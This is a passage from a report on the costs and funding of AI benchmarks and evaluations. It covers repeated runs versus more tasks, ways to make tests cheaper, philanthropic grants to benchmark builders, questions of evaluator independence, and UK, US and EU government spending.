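where n is the number of tasks and k the number of repeats. B measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and W measures how much the result varies when the model tries the same task again. In this example, B is 0.15 and W is 0.10. The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

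| Test | Rollouts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 tasks, eight times each | 400 | 5.7 |
| 50 tasks, unlimited repeats | Unlimited | 5.5 |
| 400 tasks, once each | 400 | 2.5 |

Running a 50-task benchmark eight times costs eight times as much as running it once and removes only a fifth of the error. Running 400 different tasks once each would take the same 400 rollouts and remove almost two-thirds of the error. Hugging Face calculates that eight repeats would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000. The HAL benchmarks that Ndzomga studied would still have only 45 to 307 tasks each, so much of the uncertainty would remain.

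Evaluators still repeat runs on existing tasks because new tasks are so expensive. At $2,700 each, the rate in the budget for 300 expert-level questions, 350 new tasks would cost $945,000, while 350 more rollouts at HAL's average price would cost $644. The new tasks could be reused for every later model, but few academic groups could afford to create them.

Repeats are also more useful if someone cares only about those 50 tasks, because the variation between tasks then doesn't matter. In that case, eight repeats cut the standard error from 4.5 points to 1.6. Comparing two models on the same tasks also reduces error, because some of the luck in choosing easy or hard tasks cancels out.

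Repeated runs can also measure reliability, which a single attempt can't. The model in the example scores about 50% on any one pass, but it solves only about 30% of the tasks in all eight attempts. A model that always solved the same 25 tasks and never the other 25 would get the same average score but be much more useful to a company that needs to know which jobs it can hand over. CFAgentBench, which runs every task five times, found that ranking models by single attempts would put them in the wrong order for users who need consistent results. HAL has paused its testing of new models to work on measuring reliability.

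### Making tests cheaper

Evaluators can save a lot on plain question-answering tests by asking fewer questions. HELM, a large Stanford test suite from 2022, cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. Hugging Face cites later work showing that HELM could use 1/100 to 1/200 of the computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another project cut MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Such large cuts work because large question sets are repetitive, so a few well-chosen questions can separate most models. One version of HELM runs a cheap test on every model and an expensive one only on the leaders.

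Agent benchmarks have much less to cut, since many have only a few dozen tasks. Ndzomga's method keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that half of agents solve give the most information about ability, because that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve the task. The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and mostly preserved the rankings. The saving is a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. If HAL could make the average cut of 63% on every benchmark, eight repeats would still cost about $118,000, three times its original bill.

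The method also requires first running 5 to 15 agents on the full benchmark to find out which tasks are of medium difficulty. SciCode had only four such tasks out of 65, too few to rank agents reliably. A big jump in agents' ability can make the chosen tasks too easy, and then the evaluator has to run the full set again. The shortened tests also predict rankings much better than they predict scores, especially with an unfamiliar scaffold. That makes them a poor choice for an evaluator who needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability.

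In all of these results, researchers judge a short test by how well it reproduces the long test's ranking of models. If the long test has only 50 tasks, some differences in that ranking may be due to chance, and a perfect short version would reproduce those chance differences too.

Evaluators can also save money by stopping runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a small program on the records of earlier agents to predict whether a run would succeed, and stopped the run once the prediction was certain enough. On three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of agents' steps. The predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and agents' scores shifted by only one or two percentage points on average. The saving is modest, but it adds to any saving from dropping tasks. The method needs records of earlier runs, though, and its predictions could be wrong for an agent that works in a new way.

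Tests that involve training models have hardly any room for savings. Testing a model design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, requires training it for 12 hours on each dataset at each of five learning rates, which are settings that control how fast a model learns. That takes 960 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and costs about $2,400. Dropping a dataset or shortening the training would change what the test measures, and Hugging Face knows of no general method for cutting the cost without doing so.

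One way around the problem is to do all the training in advance. For NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good neural-network designs, researchers used over 100 years of processor time to train networks so that others could look up the results. This works only when the benchmark's builders can list every possible design beforehand, which they can't do for an open-ended research task.

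### Why costs are falling and rising

The price of reaching a given score can fall while the price of testing the best model rises, because the best model keeps changing. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends. In their example, the price of inference (running a trained model) falls tenfold, but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much inference, so the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one did.

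Suppose that testing this year's best model costs $1,000. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, getting the same score next year would cost $100 to $200, but testing next year's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. They estimate that scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, would have improved only about half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed the same.

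Later estimates agree that a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper, but differ on how fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall at 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases this on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline over 2025 and 2026, with quality-adjusted prices roughly halving each year. Much of the difference is probably because Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracked the prices that sellers posted across the market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task, on which an evaluator's bill depends, had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token got cheaper.

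The cost of testing the leading models doesn't rise with every release. The Decoder reports that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 then cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used fewer of them, so the cost per task rose by only about 60%.

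Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year. Evaluators would save money by waiting for prices to fall, but many more people will soon be able to afford to use those capabilities, including any that are dangerous. Some tests therefore need to be run early, so that governments and companies have time to prepare.

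## How much do philanthropic funders pay, and to whom?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the easiest philanthropic funder of AI benchmarks to study because it advertised for proposals and its main donor, Good Ventures, publishes short notices of many of the grants. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Open Philanthropy's first call for benchmarks, in November 2023, offered $300,000 to $3 million per project. The funder closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. It had considered whether better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk.

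Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* reports a grant of $2,946,250, the largest publicly linked to the call. The second largest, reported in Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, was $2,937,000. The eleven grants in the table total $16.2 million, about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy awarded.

| Recipient | Grant | Ability to be tested | Notice from |
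|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Conducting and replicating research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | AI research and development | Good Ventures |
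| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research and development | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois Foundation | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based office work | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Open Philanthropy |

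Universities received eight of the eleven grants, counting Cambridge in America, which raises money for the University of Cambridge. Grants for tests of hacking and other cyber skills totaled $7.5 million, nearly half of the money in the table. The average grant was about $1.5 million, almost double the $803,400 budget for 300 expert questions. That budget didn't include software environments for agents or the cost of running models.

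Some of the money went to people who also build agents. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, co-founded All Hands AI, a company that makes a coding agent. A critic on an online forum objected that such grants help advance AI. Open Philanthropy had said at the launch that it expected most of the effort to go into measuring agents, but that some work on agents would be needed to show what existing models can do. People who build agents are probably well placed to test them, but a good benchmark also gives every developer a target to work toward.

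### What the grants produced

The two largest grants have the clearest results. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to automate scientific research, published a biology benchmark called LAB-Bench in July 2024, releasing 80% of the questions and keeping the rest private to check for contamination. A month later, Stanford researchers published Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. According to Coefficient Giving, government AI institutes in Britain and the United States used both benchmarks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench is also part of an open evaluation library hosted by the UK government, and Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* explains how to run it with a few commands.

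Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, so he is describing his own organization's success. But the government institutes published reports on their tests, so outsiders can check the claims about government use. The funder's list of benchmarks from the call that governments had used originally included a set of tasks from METR. The funder gave no amount for these tasks, and the current version of the list omits them.

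The tests were used, but they didn't stay adequate for long. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench tests skills that a dangerous hacker would need, but not the ability to find serious, previously unknown flaws in software. Coefficient Giving acknowledges both limits.

The timing makes it hard to tell what the grants paid for. Cybench came out the month after the date of the Stanford award, so the researchers must have done most of the work before they got the grant, and much of the $2.9 million may have gone into later work. A second version of LAB-Bench appeared in May 2026, about two months after FutureHouse's two-year grant would have run out.

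Two of the smaller grants probably led to published benchmarks. In December 2024, Neubig's group published TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company in which agents do office work. The paper's subtitle repeats the name of Open Philanthropy's call. In March 2025, Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois project, and colleagues published CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* reports a further $265,000 under the same call a month later, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was happy with the earlier work.

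For the other seven grants, the notices give only an amount and a purpose, so they don't show whether the recipients finished a benchmark or anyone used it. This gap in the reporting isn't evidence that the projects failed, but it means the public examples of success may be the best ones.

### The second call and other grants

Open Philanthropy opened a second call in February 2025, this time for grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It wanted harder tests of abilities that could lead to a global catastrophe, better methods for interpreting results, and secure ways for outsiders to test models. It had learned from the first call how quickly models catch up, so it suggested tasks that would take world-class experts days or more.

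Much less is public about what the second call paid for. Coefficient Giving announced a total when the first call closed, but on its page for the second it says only that applications have ended. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* describes one grant explicitly linked to the second call, for $1,922,145 over two years, awarded in June 2025. The grant supports Tatsunori Hashimoto's research on methods of measuring AI that are less likely to be distorted by factors such as style. This research may not produce a new set of tasks.

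Other grants fit the aims of the second call but came by different routes. The largest gave the OpenMined Foundation $10,943,400 over two years to support testing frontier models in secure enclaves, according to Good Ventures. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where an evaluator can test a model without seeing its inner workings or showing the test to the developer. The grant is more than twice the usual maximum under the second call and about 3.7 times the largest benchmark grant in the table. Kang received a further $680,000 for research on what capability benchmarks measure. Good Ventures attributes that grant to a separate call on AI governance.

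Improving an existing test can be much cheaper than building one. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* reports a $37,000 grant to measure how experts working as a group perform on a virology benchmark that previously had a baseline only from individuals. That is a fortieth of the average grant in the table. The $70,000 grant for FrontierMath was also small. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of evaluation results. The coalition has written a shared format for recording these results, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted. If the format becomes widely used, it could save evaluators from repeating tests that others have already paid for.

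### Evaluation's share of AI safety funding

In October 2024, a reader of Open Philanthropy's grants database counted $28 million in grants for technical AI safety so far that year and classified 68% of it, about $19 million, as funding for evaluation and benchmarking. By the same count, funding for all other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

The author made the count in a few hours, classified most grants by their names alone, and expected some errors. The count also missed the last two months of the year, and an Open Philanthropy employee replied that the database didn't yet include every approved grant. The comparison with 2022 is therefore unreliable, since a partial year will usually look smaller than a full one.

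Figures for the whole of 2024 support a weaker version of the finding. Berger reports that roughly $25 million of the roughly $50 million for technical safety research went to agent benchmarks. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put the same total at $46 million. Agent benchmarks therefore took 50 to 54% of the money. The share for all evaluation was probably somewhat higher, since the October count included more than agent benchmarks.

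Whether that was too much depends on how people respond to test results. The person who made the October count worried that evaluations would reveal dangerous AI systems without stopping anyone from building them. The Open Philanthropy employee argued that results, especially trends over time, can persuade people to pay for safeguards. The use of LAB-Bench and Cybench before release shows that governments wanted the information, but not that it changed any release.

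The concentration in 2024 was due in large part to a single call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's technical safety funding then more than tripled, to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving didn't publish a separate figure for evaluation. If spending on benchmarks had stayed at $25 million, it would have fallen to 16% of the total, and keeping the 2024 share would have required about $85 million. Berger thinks the earlier spending was too slow, so some of this growth was an attempt to catch up.

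### How Epoch AI and METR depend on donors

Project grants to universities usually add to salaries that someone else already pays. Nonprofits that specialise in studying AI depend much more on their donors. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving:

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
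| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

The October 2026 grant makes up nearly half of the total. Epoch AI's other listed donations with a stated amount add up to $2.2 million, which puts Coefficient Giving's share at about 96%. That share excludes donations below $70,000, income from contracts with companies and governments, and a Schmidt Sciences grant of unknown size. The Schmidt grant would have to exceed $3 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share below 90%.

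Very little of this money can be counted as benchmark funding. Epoch AI also studies other subjects, such as data centres, the energy used in AI training and the cost of AI development. Only one of the nine grants, $70,000 for FrontierMath, was explicitly for a benchmark, and it made up less than 0.2% of the total. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an AI investment fund, gave more ($200,000) for a pilot of a new benchmark. General support probably also paid for a good deal of benchmark work, since it covers staff and lets Epoch AI decide how to spend the money. That freedom is valuable, but Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving stopped giving and no other funder replaced it.

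METR has a wider range of donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's share was about $17 million, slightly more than the eleven benchmark grants from Open Philanthropy's first call combined. The Audacious Project brings together donors such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, but METR didn't say which of them paid for Canary.

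The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set the goal of making rigorous pre-release safety testing possible for any new AI system by 2027. Funding can pay for the necessary methods and staff, but it can't make developers submit their models or wait for the results.

METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their free tokens. Coefficient Giving isn't among METR's named donors, but in its 2026 letter it mentions supporting some of the research at organisations like METR. METR doesn't publish amounts for most of its donors, so readers can't calculate how much it depends on any one of them.

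### Can evaluators with these donors be independent?

In 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It recommends that companies rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members only appear to be independent.

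Joe Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, and that these charities create organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators of those companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave Epoch AI $600,000, has also invested in AI companies. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for instance, worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, before co-founding Guidelight, another member of the forum.

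In the essay, Bak-Coleman takes his test of independence from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which requires METR to write down any conflicts among the staff working on an assessment and ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew about them would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity stood between them and the group checking their work. He expects most people would still have doubts, even if everyone involved had good intentions.

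METR's policy covers staff on a particular assessment, whereas Bak-Coleman also applies the test to donors, which is much stricter. He gives no example of a donor changing a result, but his argument doesn't depend on one, because it is about whether the public has reason to trust the system. The direction of any bias is also unclear. An investor might prefer to hear that a company's models are safe, but many of these donors fund evaluation because they are worried about AI, and they may expect alarming results. Either pressure would be a problem, and an evaluator could face both.

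Having many donors partly protects an organisation from pressure by any one of them. METR could probably refuse a demand from one small foundation more easily than Epoch AI could refuse one from Coefficient Giving. But without knowing how much each donor gives, outsiders can't tell whether METR depends on one or two of them. Having many donors also offers less protection if many of them got rich from technology or hold shares in the same AI companies. Epoch AI has little of this protection, given where 96% of its listed donations come from. It relies instead on a commitment to editorial independence, and before agreeing to work with a partner, it asks whether it will have full control over what it publishes.

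Disclosure lets readers judge these connections for themselves, and some disclosures are frank. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* states that Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and a former unpaid adviser to METR, is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its first call that Ajeya Cotra, who led it, is married to Paul Christiano, the founder of the organisation in which METR began. Cotra has since left Coefficient Giving and now works at METR. These disclosures don't tell readers how far to discount a result, and Bak-Coleman could fairly reply that they make up most of his evidence.

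Conflict rules go further because they forbid some connections. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier described a looser policy, under which METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and stayed below half of its funding. The current rule is a clear improvement, but it doesn't cover former employees who kept their shares, or outside investors, who may have far more at stake than a junior engineer. Extending it to everyone with a large holding in AI companies would address more of Bak-Coleman's objection, but it could exclude many of the people willing to pay for this work.

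The objection matters less for a public benchmark than for a private assessment. Anyone with enough money can rerun the public part of LAB-Bench and check the scores, whoever paid for the questions. Hardly anyone can repeat an evaluator's work inside an AI company, so the public has to rely much more on the evaluator's judgment. But rerunning a public test can't show whether a donor influenced what it measures.

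Bak-Coleman also expects the reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. This removes much of the donor's personal interest in the share price, but a charity that holds the shares will have more to give away if the companies do well. Coefficient Giving predicts in its 2026 letter that the AI boom will drive "a surge of new philanthropy". Epoch AI invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, and says that any gains will help pay for its work in scenarios where that work matters most. Its budget for studying AI companies therefore partly depends on how well those companies do.

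## What do governments pay for?

Governments pay for AI evaluation mainly by employing their own testers, giving research grants, buying evaluations under contract and providing public computing. Most of the money that outsiders can trace goes to testing institutes, whose budgets don't show how much they spend on benchmarks.

Government testers can use secret information and, if the developer agrees, try a model before its release. They can also maintain a test for years, but their employer decides whether anyone outside government sees the results. Research grants usually lead to public benchmarks, because academics need to publish. Grants suit long projects better than tests needed for a model due next month, and they seldom cover upkeep. Under a contract, a government can specify exactly which test it wants and keep that test private.

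Public supercomputers are useful for testing open-weight models and for benchmarks that involve training, such as The Well. They don't help much with testing leading closed models, because developers keep those on servers they control. A researcher with free computing time on a public supercomputer still needs API credits to test them.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose research plans allot it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The plans don't split these figures between benchmarks, testing and other research. The £60 million is supposed to "maintain current operations", but it doesn't rise with inflation, and the cost of testing the best models has been rising much faster than inflation.

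HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The sentence announcing the money doesn't include the number of years it covers. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the government's whole package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, so most of the package is for things other than the institute.

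All of these figures are plans. DSIT warns that its own are a guide and may not match what it spends. The National Audit Office (2025) found that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. This is a good reason not to treat a budget as a record of spending, though it doesn't show that the institute itself underspent. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and published its first report on trends in frontier AI.

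Payments to outsiders for building evaluations are much smaller. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) records a contract worth £155,011.76 with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. That is about $200,000, or roughly a quarter of the budget for 300 expert-level questions. In October 2024, the institute set up a fund to "massively increase" its supply of tests for dangerous abilities. DSIT's award notice (2025) records a £2.3 million contract with a company called Smarter Society to administer the fund, but not how much of the money reached the people who built the tests. Even the full amount would be less than 4% of the institute's planned budget for 2025/26.

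The institute's grant programmes are larger, but they mainly pay for other kinds of safety research:

- The Alignment Project awarded over £27 million in its first round for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project.
- The Challenge Fund has £5 million for research on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.
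- The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks, which makes at most £4 million.

These programmes could total about £36 million, compared with under £2.5 million for the two evaluation contracts. Some of the grants may well produce new tests, but counting all of the £36 million as benchmark funding would be badly misleading.

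### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most budget documents use the old name. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the previous two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that amount at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

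*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget slightly higher, at $11.0 million, and IFP, a think tank, puts it at $15 million. The text accompanying the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allots at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI. Some of the rest may also support work on benchmarks, but the published totals don't list that work separately.

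The administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027. Gates and Szakal write that this would pay for work including tests of commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and studies of leading Chinese models. The request would increase CAISI's funding but cut funding for the laboratories of NIST, its parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress hasn't decided yet. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December 2026.

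An agency can end up with much less money for AI than it requests. For fiscal year 2025, NIST (2024) requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 new posts for AI research, testing and standards. Congress kept the agency's core funding flat, and NIST planned to put $10.0 million of that existing money into AI.

Congress is also considering a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, though an authorisation only permits spending and doesn't provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the figure to $100 million but then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knows how much the centre needs. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger CAISI, with its own high-security computing, would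 cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

CAISI's staff do a lot of benchmark work themselves. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists building benchmarks for chemical and biological models, checking whether existing benchmarks measure what they should, and working out how to give partial credit on hard agent tasks. But as of 30 September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. More funding would help with salaries, but it might not persuade people to join an agency with an uncertain future.

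Research grants have a longer history in the US. In the 1980s, the defence research agency DARPA funded TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences for testing speech recognition, and NIST helped prepare it for release. More recently, the Princeton researchers behind SWE-bench acknowledged a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science. Grants like this usually support a researcher's wider programme, so the size of the grant doesn't show how much the benchmark cost. They are also subject to the same budget disputes as NIST. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the administration wants deep cuts at the NSF as well, although Congress largely rejected similar proposals for 2026.

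Academics can apply for computing through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024. Roll Call reports that a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make it permanent. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, worries that advanced AI research will otherwise happen only inside large companies. The British equivalent is Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how much of either resource goes to evaluation.

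### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. In 2025, it asked for outside help with assessing the risks of these models, in a tender worth €9,080,000. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* explains that five of the six contracts on offer each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
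- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI and society interact

For each risk, the contractors must run workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm could happen and what level of model ability should cause concern. They then build evaluations based on this work. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the new evaluation tools will be "private to the Commission".

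At least two of the winners are publicly known. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced that the AI Office had chosen it and its collaborators for the work on sociotechnical risks. METR has a technical assistance contract on loss of control that appears to come from the same tender, and describes it as a small part of its income. Neither gives the value of its contract. If the tender's total were split equally, each of the six contracts would be worth about €1.5 million, slightly more than the average benchmark grant from Open Philanthropy's first call. But the EU contracts also have to pay for the workshops, so less may be left for building tests.

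### Announced, committed and spent

The main figures for the UK, US and EU are mostly plans or upper limits. The firmest are the values of signed contracts, but even these are not records of money spent on benchmarks.

| Money | Amount | Stage | Part for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2026/27 | £60 million | Planned | No published split |
| UK institute, extra funding | £120 million | Announced in October 2026 | No published split |
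| UK fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | Contract awarded | All for evaluations, less an unknown administration cost |
| UK contract with Rethink Priorities | £155,012 | Contract awarded | All |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | Grants awarded | Mainly alignment research |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated by Congress | No published split |
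| CAISI, fiscal year 2027 | $28 million | Requested | No published split |
| CAISI, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | In a bill that isn't yet law | No published split |
| EU technical assistance | €9.08 million | At least one contract awarded | Evaluations, workshops and other help |

An institute can run tests that others have built, as the British and American institutes did with LAB-Bench and Cybench, and spend its own money on staff who understand the results. Low spending on benchmarks therefore wouldn't prove that governments neglect them. But without a breakdown of their spending, outsiders can't tell whether the institutes are paying to repair and replace those tests or leaving that to the original funders.

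### Slow purchases and quick ones

Public purchasing can take longer than a benchmark stays useful. The EU tender opened at the beginning of May 2025 (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025), and bids were due by 25 August (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). The AI Office therefore had to wait almost four months before it could choose a bidder, and longer to receive a test. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. A government that specifies a test in detail at the start of a tender could well find it too easy by the time it arrives.

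The British contracts show that governments can buy faster, but with less competition and openness. For its evaluation fund, DSIT used an existing pool of approved suppliers and awarded the contract 12 days after bids closed. It awarded the earlier contract without a competition, on the grounds that only Rethink Priorities could do the work for technical reasons. That may be true, since few organisations were building such tests in early 2024, but others had no chance to show that they could do it too.

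Work under the evaluation fund also had to finish by 31 March 2025, just over five months after the award. Epoch AI gave its full-time authors about that long just to write problems for FrontierMath. The public notice of the award came out in October 2025, half a year after the contract ended, too late for other builders to learn from it what the institute was looking for.

### Legal powers and political control

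Unlike a charity, a government can make companies submit to the tests it pays for, if it has a law to that effect. The AI Office wants its private evaluations for enforcing the AI Act, so a bad result could have legal consequences. Companies work with CAISI only voluntarily, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither they nor the rest of the federal government have any legal duty to act on its findings. Raising CAISI's budget to $100 million wouldn't change that, so the law probably matters more than the amount of money for getting access to models.

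Political control can also disrupt the work. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. The next month, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. ABC News reports that Burns's replacement resigned within months and that officials have since asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

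Britain made a milder change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* describes a focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers announced the change openly and the institute kept working, but a researcher building a test for other harms could reasonably conclude that the government had become less likely to pay for it.

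### Secret tests

Governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that they can't share with academics, and they can use this knowledge to write more realistic tests. For example, Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI's cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

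Secrecy prevents developers from training on a test, and it keeps realistic tests of hacking or weapons skills away from people who could misuse them. But a classified benchmark could have as many errors as FrontierMath did, and far fewer people would be able to notice them. Having outside experts with security clearances check a sample of the items would reduce this risk without making the items public.

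The reasons for a government to also keep most of its results secret are less clear. Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House in June 2026 after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He supports the NSA's involvement but argues that published findings help other researchers and benchmark builders. In November, ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. Later that month, though, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on draft guidance for evaluators ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). Outsiders can therefore still learn something about the testing methods the centre recommends, but much less about the models' results.

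### Developers' money in public programmes

AI developers also fund some public programmes. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* records that OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million to provide, but the lab would need a lot of money to replace them.

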